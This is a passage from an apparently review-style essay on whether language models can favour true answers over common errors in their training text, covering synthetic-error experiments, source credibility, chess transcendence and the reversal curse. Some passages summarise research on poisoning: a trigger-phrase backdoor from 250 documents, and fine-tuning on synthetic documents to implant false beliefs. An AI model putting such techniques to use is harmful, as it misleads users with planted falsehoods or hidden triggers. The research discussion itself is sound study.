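On the main corpus, models below 86 million parameters score under 50%, and the smallest scores 18.6%. This probably reflects weak mathematical ability rather than a bias toward wrong answers. Krestnikov also trained models on a related corpus with no wrong solutions. The largest gave the correct answer 99.7% of the total, but the smallest gave it only 64.1%, because it had not learned the mathematics well enough to rule out the alternatives. A score below 50% is therefore hard to interpret, but weak ability can't explain a score above 50%.

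The 59% could also come from a model that has not moved any probability towards the truth. Krestnikov notes that the measure is the correct solution's share of the listed solutions, not the model's total probability of being right. It leaves out any probability that the model gives to strings that are neither correct nor on the list of possible errors. For example, a model could put 50% on the correct solution, 35% on the listed errors and 15% on errors that the program never makes. The correct solution's share would then be 50/(50 + 35), or 59%. Until someone publishes the total probabilities, the 59% supports "partly filtered" at most.

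Krestnikov also varied the number of wrong solutions for each correct one, again with random slips and 86 million parameters:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency matching | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The first figure is lower than 59.0% because this test includes some problems that the main test left out. The share falls as errors increase, but it stays above the baseline. The gap appears to widen from 6 points to 16, but some of that comes from differences in solution length. Krestnikov claims only that the preference doesn't shrink, and each figure comes from just two training runs.

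In the last row, four out of five solutions are wrong, yet the correct one may still be the model's most likely answer. If the model gives the correct solution 36% and spreads the remaining 64% evenly over about eight possible errors per problem, each error gets about 8%. Even if the model exactly matched the frequencies in the text, the correct solution would get 20% and each error about 10%. Greedy decoding would then output the correct solution although most of the text contradicts it. This requires no preference for truth, because the wrong solutions are split among different errors.

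Krestnikov's models do behave this way when they write their own solutions. After training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the 86-million-parameter models, using greedy decoding, solved 52.8% of problems if the training errors were random and 35.5% if they were coherent. Neither group ever got multi-step arithmetic right. Meaningless noise seems to do even less damage. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that making 5% of the training data random noise raised the prediction loss by only 0.2%.

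### Errors that follow a rule

The models show no clear preference between correct algebra and a coherent false version. They give the correct solution the higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of cases, depending on model size. Krestnikov first claimed that coherent errors make models choose the correct solution less often than chance, but withdrew the claim in the November 2026 version of the paper. The false solutions are about half a token shorter on average, and a shorter string tends to get a higher probability because the model multiplies fewer numbers below one. Among solutions of equal length, the share is 46.7% to 49.3%, and on the second corpus it is within a point of 50% at every size.

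When the coherent error is more common than the truth, the models usually give it the higher probability. With 60% of solutions using the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model gives the false answer the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with 80% it does so in 90%. A model that matched the training frequencies perfectly would favor the false answer in every pair even at 60%, so the 28% of pairs where this model doesn't are more likely due to the imprecision of a very small model than to a tendency to favor the correct rule.

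The same thing happens in ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed names, dates and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs, always replacing a given detail with the same wrong one. Models trained on a half-and-half mixture of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability 46% to 49% of the time. The test with random replacements gave no usable result, because there were nearly 2,800 possible wrong names. With that many, even a model trained on clean text gives the wrong names, taken together, more probability than the right one.

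One exception comes from a separate set of experiments, in which Krestnikov used a single-rule error of a different design and the correct solution held 55.6% to 63.0% at all four sizes. That rule leaves the rest of the solution correct, which may be relevant, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation. An error that follows a consistent rule can therefore still be filtered out.

Krestnikov found a second hint by building checks from other areas of mathematics into the coherent-error corpus. With these checks, the smallest models chose the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and the largest in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. A false rule that works within algebra may be harder to maintain when it has to fit with other results. This would be an important limit on the main finding, but Krestnikov measured it only with the pairwise test, and the added checks may have inflated the scores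 by letting errors take more forms.

### Errors the model can predict

Krestnikov's original compression account implied that a more complicated set of errors should be easier to reject. One experiment generated each wrong answer with a false rule chosen at random from several. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the models' success in pairwise tests rose from 79.1% to 90.1%, as predicted, but the correct solution's share of the total fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. A second experiment made the false rule longer by giving it more constants to store, and again only the pairwise results improved. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system and that it appears in models of every size.

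A newer experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Each wrong answer to a multiplication differs from the correct one by some offset, and each problem has about 17 possible wrong answers. Krestnikov kept this list fixed and varied only the method of choosing from it. In one version the choice was random. In another, a table of ten offsets set the error according to the last digit of one of the numbers. For example, if the table adds 4 whenever that digit is 7, the corpus always gives 12 × 7 as 88. Other versions used the last digits of two or three numbers, or a formula involving every number in the problem, though the models never learned that formula.

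Krestnikov tested the models on problems that were not in the training data:

| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Model sizes | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 418M to 3.08B | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula the models never learned | 418M to 3.08B | 53.2–56.1% |
| From the last digits of two or three numbers | 418M and 474M | 47.6–49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 418M to 3.08B | 43.1–44.7% |

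The errors are equally deterministic in the last three rows, but the correct answer keeps its advantage only when the models can't predict which error will appear. Separate models trained on a single coherent rule stayed within one percentage point of 50% at all five sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Models trained without errors scored above 96%, so the larger models could do the arithmetic.

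These models still favour the correct answer over the false table's answer, giving it 64% to 72% of the probability shared between the two. Its share drops to 43% when the other errors on the list are counted. The models may be less confident in general, and Krestnikov saved only the ratios between probabilities, which can't distinguish lower confidence from a real shift towards the false table. The corpora also contain different problems, so the models trained on them may differ in skill.

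Krestnikov worked alone and without funding, and most of the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics. The models with over a billion parameters were trained for less than half a pass through their training text, with at most two runs per condition. Even the basic preference against random errors may depend on the type of network. On new problems, a 418-million-parameter model with a recent design scored 56.8%, but a 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 scored 51.2%, which is too close to chance to count as a preference. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

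### How models learn which sources to follow

In Krestnikov's main corpora, nothing at the start of a problem shows whether the solution will be right. But web pages come with signs of who wrote them, and the mixture formula for kinds of source implies that a model should use these signs to predict what a page will say. That alone would make the model good at imitating each source. Some experiments suggest that the signs also affect what models repeat later, when the text no longer shows the source.

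In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful sources resemble each other enough for a model to treat them as a group. They tested this with a small transformer trained on equations from several invented sources. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each source tended to use either the true meanings or the false ones. Some sources appeared in training with only three of the four symbols. The researchers then tested how the model continued equations from these sources that used the fourth symbol.

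The model's predictions about a new source depended on the other sources in the corpus. In one corpus, two sources were reliable on all four symbols and one was unreliable on all of them. Given a new source that had been reliable on three symbols, the model predicted that it would also be right about the fourth. In the other corpus, each fully observed source was right about a different pair of symbols. There the model predicted that the same new source would be wrong about the fourth symbol, because the source it most resembled was wrong about that symbol. Both corpora contained correct uses of every symbol, but the second had no group of sources that were right about all four.

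Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, a language model already trained to follow instructions, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same test, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic grader. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Facts about blood types don't help answer questions about climate, so the training must have changed something more general. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement.

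Some of the change may be in the model's style of answering. As the researchers point out, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, human graders found that truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers still lowered it to 31%. The experiment also shows what extra training can elicit from a model, not what a base model would say unprompted. The theory offers no way for a model to learn a fact that no source in the corpus gets right.

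In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies for each, which disagreed on birthplace, university, employer and other facts. Five biographies gave one version of the facts in the style of a newspaper, for example, and five gave the other version in the style of a novel. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 further on this text and tested which version it gave a higher probability when the facts were stated in short, plain sentences.

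The model favored the newspaper version in 63.9% of cases against novels and in 60.7% against social media posts. It favored correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones in 59.5%. Each version was equally common, so the model was using something besides frequency. Matching the style of the test sentences can't alone explain the result, because the model favored newspapers just as often when the researchers wrote those sentences like a novel. The preference grew with model size in another family of models.

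But a formal style doesn't make a text true, and both versions of each biography were fiction. Li and colleagues think that models learn to favour the kinds of text that agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added plain biographies that supported one group more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's claims even about people for whom there was no supporting text. The preference for newspaper style over novels also vanished when supporting biographies agreed with both equally often, and it reversed when nine in ten agreed with the novels.

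This mechanism uses majority agreement to judge sources rather than individual claims, so a model can favor a claim that appears on few pages if those pages come from a source that usually agrees with the others. People often judge unfamiliar reports this way, and it works well as long as most of the corpus is right about the things a model can cross-check. It would lead the model to discount a source that usually disagrees with the others, even if that source is usually correct.

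*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that a source's past reliability can affect how much a model later learns from it. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, this time without questions and answers. The model learned more from statements that began with the previously reliable string, although nothing in this second stage rewarded it for doing so.

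The effect is small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. In one test, the model learned better from text marked with a string it had never seen before than from text marked with the reliable string. Learned distrust of the unreliable source would explain this better than learned trust of the reliable one, but the researchers say they are unsure of the explanation, and the result disappeared when they combined the two stages of training. When a string was reliable 95% of the time instead of always, the model tended to follow the text it marked even where that text contradicted the questions and answers. A model can therefore accept a false statement because its source is usually reliable.

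Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to these findings in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, on thousands of synthetic articles, textbook passages and other documents that all supported one false claim, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model adopted the claim about as fully whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect somewhat, but it mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly.

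The results may differ because Slocum and colleagues' new documents all agreed with each other, so the model never had to choose between a credible document and a less credible one, while Li and colleagues forced that choice on every fact. Credibility may matter when sources disagree but hardly at all when they agree. Still, Slocum and colleagues used a much larger model and realistic documents, and their result is a reason to doubt that famous names alone have much effect in training.

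In their study, between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough to implant a false claim. When the claim was plausible, the model also used it in related tasks and defended it in debate. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge needed more documents and remained fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted well how effective the training would be. What a model has already learned about a subject is therefore a partial defence against a consistent falsehood, though here that knowledge came from earlier pre-training and from post-training, not from the documents in dispute.

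Repetition can also outweigh credibility when the contradiction is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible claim reversed this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently favoured the more reliable source when, for example, an encyclopaedia and a Reddit post disagreed. Both papers tested how models use contradictory text in a prompt, not how they learn from it in training. Contradictions within the training data have received far less attention, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies of how they affect what a model remembers.

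The number of documents may also matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents could teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. However, the clean text had no information about what should follow the trigger, so the experiment didn't test competing claims.

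### Which kind of error is a misconception?

These experiments are most relevant to whether a model can prefer a correct answer that is no more common than its rival. Krestnikov's larger models seem to do so slightly when the errors are scattered, but they generally don't when the error is consistent, unless the source or some connection with other text favours the correct answer. How much this matters for a model trained on the web depends on which sort of error the web contains.

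Web text contains many typing mistakes, misremembered dates and arithmetic slips, but these errors are scattered across different wrong answers. If 30 pages give the right birth year for a minor politician and 70 give wrong ones spread over a decade, the right year is probably still the most common answer, and a model that favors common answers will usually give it.

People who hold a misconception, however, give the *same* wrong answer. Most people who get Australia's capital wrong say Sydney, not Ballarat or Cairns, because they make the mistake for the same reason. Others then copy them. Krestnikov likens common human falsehoods to the coherent errors in the experiments, and that seems right. Some misconceptions may be worse than a single false rule, since a model can learn which questions they affect. The majority argument is therefore strongest for the errors people worry about most.

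Misconceptions conflict with text about related facts, which Krestnikov's false algebra mostly did not. A page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia conflicts with pages about Parliament, embassies and the federal budget, few of which were written to correct the mistake. If a model can connect these pages, they all count as evidence against the error, along with direct statements that the capital is Canberra. The experiments with built-in checks and with implausible claims both suggest this, but neither shows a base model rejecting a popular error because its implications conflict with other text.

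The corpus of 1633 would be a hard case in nearly every respect. The Earth-centred system was one consistent theory, and most of the learned, formal texts of the time supported it. A model that gave more weight to sources that agreed with the rest of the corpus would have favoured Ptolemy's followers over Galileo. Its best chance of favouring Galileo would have been to connect the arguments about the heavens with the tables of observations.

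## Doing better than the sources

A language model can improve on the people it imitates even if it always agrees with the majority. If people make different mistakes, the most common answer to each question may be correct even though everyone gets some questions wrong. A model that always gave the most common answer would then outscore all of them, as in the example of the hundred writers who each know 80 of 100 capitals. The improvement in this case comes from the model's preference for common answers, which Felin and Holweg treat as a weakness.

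### Sampling as a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. They consider $k$ sources, each with its own probabilities for answering any question, and a score for every possible answer. The training text contains equally many answers from every source to every question. The weights in the source-mixture formula are then equal, so a model that minimises the prediction loss averages the sources' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is the average of theirs:

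$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\ \le\ \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $R$ is the expected score, $\hat f$ is the model and $f_i$ is the $i$-th source. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model never scores higher than the best source. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit anything.

Lowering the sampling temperature can help a model do better than its sources. Suppose that in some chess position 30% of players find the best move and 7% choose each of ten bad moves. A model that matches these shares plays the best move 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the sampling program squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the best move gets 0.09/(0.09 + 10 × 0.0049), or about 65%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely move, plays the best move every time, even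 though 70% of the players chose a bad one.

Now suppose that 40% of players make the *same* mistake, 30% find the best move, and the other 30% scatter over ten bad moves.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes: best move | 30% | 65% | 100% |
| Shared mistake: best move | 30% | 35% | 0% |
| Shared mistake: that mistake | 40% | 62% | 100% |

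With greedy decoding, the model always makes the shared mistake, so any player who sometimes finds the best move does better in this position.

Zhang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding beats the best source if and only if sampling at every sufficiently low temperature does too. (Their formula for temperature differs from the usual one, but the two agree in the limit of greedy decoding.) A model can also outperform its source when there is only one. If someone knows all the answers but occasionally picks one at random, a model trained on that person's answers can avoid the resulting mistakes.

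The proof also covers specialists who know nothing outside their own fields. Suppose ten specialists each know a different tenth of the questions and guess at random among 100 possible answers to the rest. Each is right about 11% of the time, and so is the model at a temperature of 1. But on each question, the correct answer has a probability of 10.9% and each wrong answer has 0.9%. Greedy decoding therefore gets every question right, although 89% of the answers in the training text are wrong. Calling this a majority vote is a little misleading, since the winning answer needs only more votes than any other.

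### Chess players rated 1000

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, taken from a collection of about a billion games. The training text gave each game's moves and result, but no board positions, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to levels rated from about 1550 to 2140. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

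At a temperature of 0.001, where sampling is nearly greedy, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At high temperatures, neither surpassed the best players in its training data. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass its best players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, near-greedy sampling raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. The model chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it was still far from expert play. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the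 most likely move avoids many of the blunders.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' choices did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, this measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. A simpler possibility is that a model of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

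After about move 15, nearly every game reaches a position that isn't in the training data, so the vote can't be a simple count of past moves from that position. The model has to treat different positions as similar before it can combine what players did in them. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in the model's internal activity, which grouped positions partly by which side was winning. So even though the gain here comes from a preference for common answers, the model needs some generalisation to work out what the common answer would be.

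Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

### People write about what they know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to sources that write about different subjects. They built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts, and trained language models on paragraphs written by simulated sources. Because the world was fictional, the models couldn't have learned the facts beforehand.

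Their first experiment repeats the vote with facts instead of chess moves. Each source knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest, such as the wrong country for a city. With 100 sources, GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to the sources' 20%. The number of sources matters because, with only five, an average of one would know any given fact, so the correct answer would often get no more votes than a wrong one. With 100 sources, about 20 give the correct answer, while the other 80 split their votes among different wrong answers.

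These errors were independent, which makes the task much easier than learning from the web. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. Their second route, skill selection, is meant for that situation and relies on people writing more about subjects they understand. Suppose nine people in ten think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but the tenth knows it is Canberra and writes about Australian government twenty times as often as each of the others. Then 20 of every 29 statements are correct, or 69%, and a model that favours the most common answer in the text gives Canberra, even though most people believe it is Sydney.

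This also removes the barrier at a temperature of 1, because Zhang and colleagues' proof assumed equal weights for the sources on every question. Take a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's. Each averages 50% across both fields. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that exactly matches the text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that beating two sources, $a$ and $b$, in this way requires

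$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two sources' expected scores on a question, and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are their shares of the text about it. In words, the better source on a question must tend to write more about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and also wrote more about everything, the condition would be met, but adding the cryptographer's text could only make a temperature-1 model worse than the lawyer.

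In the experiment, each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and the researchers varied how closely the sources kept to the subjects they knew. With enough sources, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy, and it was more accurate when the sources kept more closely to those subjects. The strictest setting is more favorable than real web text, because its sources never write about an area where they are wrong about everything, and people on the internet sometimes do.

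The economist Tom Cunningham described the same mechanism earlier, in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023). He notes that a model will answer questions about water as a hydrologist would and questions about insects as an entomologist would, but will also answer questions about astrology as an astrologer would. He expects specialisation to make a model worse than the average person on subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed their supposed traits as facts. Cunningham's account makes Felin and Holweg's prediction about astrology in 1633 more plausible than their general argument does, because the people who wrote most about astrology mostly believed in it.

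### Combining facts from different sources

Voting and selection both require at least one source to have the answer, but skill generalisation, Abreu and colleagues' third route, does not. One source might include the name of an invented film's screenwriter, and another might include the award that writer received, but neither has both facts. The model has to combine them to name the award received by the film's screenwriter.

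Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six million paragraphs of single facts. To show the model what two-step questions look like, they added 80,000 two-step facts that a single source could have worked out. The model correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that no source could answer, compared with the 20% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequent award. Writing the facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%.

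These gains are modest, because the model knew nearly all the single facts but still got about two-thirds of the combinations wrong. When the researchers let it write down the intermediate answer first, accuracy rose to over 60%. As they point out, this changes the problem. Once the model has written the screenwriter's name, some source could have answered the next question.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that a model should learn to combine facts. Storing each two-step fact separately takes one table entry per fact. Storing only the single facts and looking up two in turn takes one entry per single fact, plus some fixed overhead. A learner that favors the smaller table should start combining facts once the training text contains more two-step examples than single facts plus the overhead. The artificial world has 54,500 single facts, and the model saw 80,000 two-step examples. Unless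 the overhead is very large, a learner that always chose the simplest explanation would have answered every question correctly. The model scored 34%, which suggests that real training only weakly favors this kind of simplicity, or has trouble finding the simple solution.

Newer results also suggest that models have difficulty with two-step reasoning when they can't write out intermediate steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, then asks for the birth year of one of those other people. All the facts are in the prompt, in seven short sentences, so the model doesn't have to recall any from training. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. None of the tested designs did reliably better than that, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens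 of training. The ability does emerge eventually, but much later than simple recall.

### Hints scattered across documents

A model might also work out something that the training text only implies, by combining many small pieces of evidence. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between named cities and cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No example said that City 50337 was Paris, and the researchers left out all cities within 2,000 km of it and added noise to the distances.

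The model correctly identified the city behind the code name 56% of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. Nobody had ever written about City 50337, so the model had no common answer to repeat.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained on the outcomes of individual coin flips learned something about the coin's bias, even though distinguishing a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but in 22 of 24 cases the probabilities they assigned showed which of the two coins they had seen. Models trained on inputs and outputs of a hidden function, such as $x+14$, could often write its definition in code.

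When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in a prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on the cities. The trained models therefore probably made the connection during training, rather than recalling individual distances and doing the geometry when asked.

These experiments have two important limits. First, they gave an existing chat model narrow additional training, with thousands of examples about each hidden fact. On the web, the relevant hints would be mixed with a vast amount of unrelated text. Second, the model already knew about whatever was hidden. It had learned about Paris from ordinary text and only had to attach a new name to it, which is easier than discovering a city that nobody had described. The models were also unreliable on more complicated problems, such as identifying two functions that took turns producing the data. GPT-4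 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both attempted, but Treutlein and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in more than size.

Later research has found this kind of inference in models' descriptions of their own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises experiments by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code could say that its code was insecure. In another, training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it behave more generally as if it were living in the 19th century. Both results came from training done after pre-training, so they show that gradient descent can make such inferences from scattered evidence, but not how often this happens in pre-training.

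### Facts learned in only one direction

The reversal failure is the result hardest to reconcile with the view that prediction leads to understanding. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". On questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time, but when given the name and asked for the person's description, it was right 0.1% of the time.

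For facts that gave the name before the description, the researchers also checked whether prompting with the description made the correct name even slightly more probable than a random one. They found no detectable difference. More paraphrases, larger models and extra facts written in both orders didn't help. The model can infer the name from the description when the original sentence is in its prompt, so the problem is in how it stores or retrieves what it learned in training.

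Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but for the pairs it got right, it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son, probably because people seldom write about the mother first. This is a clear case of a model depending on what people usually write, even when the missing answer follows immediately from a fact it can state.

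But models can learn some inverse relationships. Treutlein and colleagues' models could work backwards from a function's output to its input after seeing only the forward order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this worked because the functions were simple and the model already knew how to invert them, whereas the link between a name and a description is arbitrary. Models also shouldn't reverse every sentence. "Canberra is a city" doesn't mean that any city is Canberra, so *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse only for relations with a valid inverse.

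Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse, a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from its training text, remains even after training on trillions of tokens. Word frequencies are very uneven, so many facts are rare however large the corpus, and a rare fact may appear in only one order. The researchers reduced the failure by also training on text with the word order reversed.

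In 2026, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found accuracy near zero with ordinary next-token training, even when many other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. They had more success with examples that began with a copy of the sentence containing blanks, followed by the full sentence. The model then had to predict the first name from the second. This raised accuracy to 45% on invented celebrities, but to only 17% on comparisons between nonsense words. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts, so they had gained a second memory rather than a more general understanding of the first. (The researchers looked only for linear relationships between the two, and a more complicated connection could exist.)

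Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, challenge the idea that next-token training can't solve the reversal curse. They added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", to training data that said who Alice's husband was. When given the husband, a 1-billion-parameter model could then name the wife about half the time, up from almost never. They also prove that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, training on the original facts alone gives all the candidate wives equal scores, while adding the extra sentences gives the correct wife the highest score.

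The fix is fragile, since the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names. Still, a small change to the text greatly changed generalisation under the same prediction loss, so the loss alone can't explain the failure.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers also helps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the best models had stored most of them but often couldn't recall them directly. Reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, with especially large gains on rare facts and reversed questions. A model that fails a reversed question when answering directly may therefore still have the information it needs.

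### Better than everyone, with the same misconceptions

Cunningham points out that "better than humans" could mean better than the average person, better than the best person overall, or better than the best person *on each question*. A model can achieve the first two through voting and specialisation. The third requires an answer nobody has, so the model must either combine what different people know or notice a pattern they missed.

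Cunningham suggests that a model trained on astronomical records might learn such a pattern but use it only in response to certain prompts. It might answer as an astronomer of the time would if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but predict the true position if given the beginning of a record of where an observer saw Venus on that date. The example is hypothetical, and in 2023 he knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way.

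There is good evidence for the weaker claim that an imitator can outperform each of its sources. Zhang and colleagues' chess models did, and so did Abreu and colleagues' models of an invented world. In both cases, much of the gain came from preferring common answers, which helps only where people's errors are scattered or where the people who know most also write most. It does not correct an error that most of the text repeats.

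A model can therefore beat all its sources and still repeat their shared misconceptions. Suppose the hundred writers make scattered mistakes on 95 of the capitals, but most of them give the same wrong answer for each of the other five, such as Sydney for Australia. A model that always chose the most common answer would get the 95 right, compared with 80 for each writer, but miss the other five.

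## How closely trained models follow common answers

Most evidence about models trained on the web is correlational, because researchers usually have to estimate how often each answer appears in the text, and few can afford to retrain a model to test the effect of changing the text.

Frequency can also affect a model in two ways. The model may favor an answer because it appears more often than its rivals, as in the majority argument, or it may learn an answer better because the training text repeats it more. Suppose ten pages mention a minor poet's birthplace and all ten give the correct one. A model that still gets the birthplace wrong does so because it has seen the fact too few times to learn it, not because it follows the majority.

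### Facts that few pages mention

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large question sets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a base model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

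People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then training another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The removed documents made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly failed those too.

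By extrapolation, they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. This treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks the fact, and newer results suggest that it often doesn't. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, researchers gave models a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without written reasoning, though, they still couldn't recall 25% to 33% of the facts when the question came without the passage. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in how often the best models had stored them, but often by more than 25 points in how often the models could recall them. (Even the obscure facts came from Wikipedia, so this says little about a fact that appears once in a forum post.)

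Model size matters as well as frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against publication databases. The topics ranged from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the accuracy of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, with this formula:

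$$\text{quality}=\sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P+\beta\log_{10}S+\gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation. The score rose by about 0.22 with a tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama family, and by about 0.08 with a tenfold increase in publications across all four families.

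Smith and colleagues suggest that a network has to store more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts interfere with each other. A frequent fact leaves a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference. The data fit this account but don't rule out others. If this account is right, it explains why models invent references, which Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not explain. The study is correlational. Its models had to follow formatting instructions, so most had presumably been through post-training.

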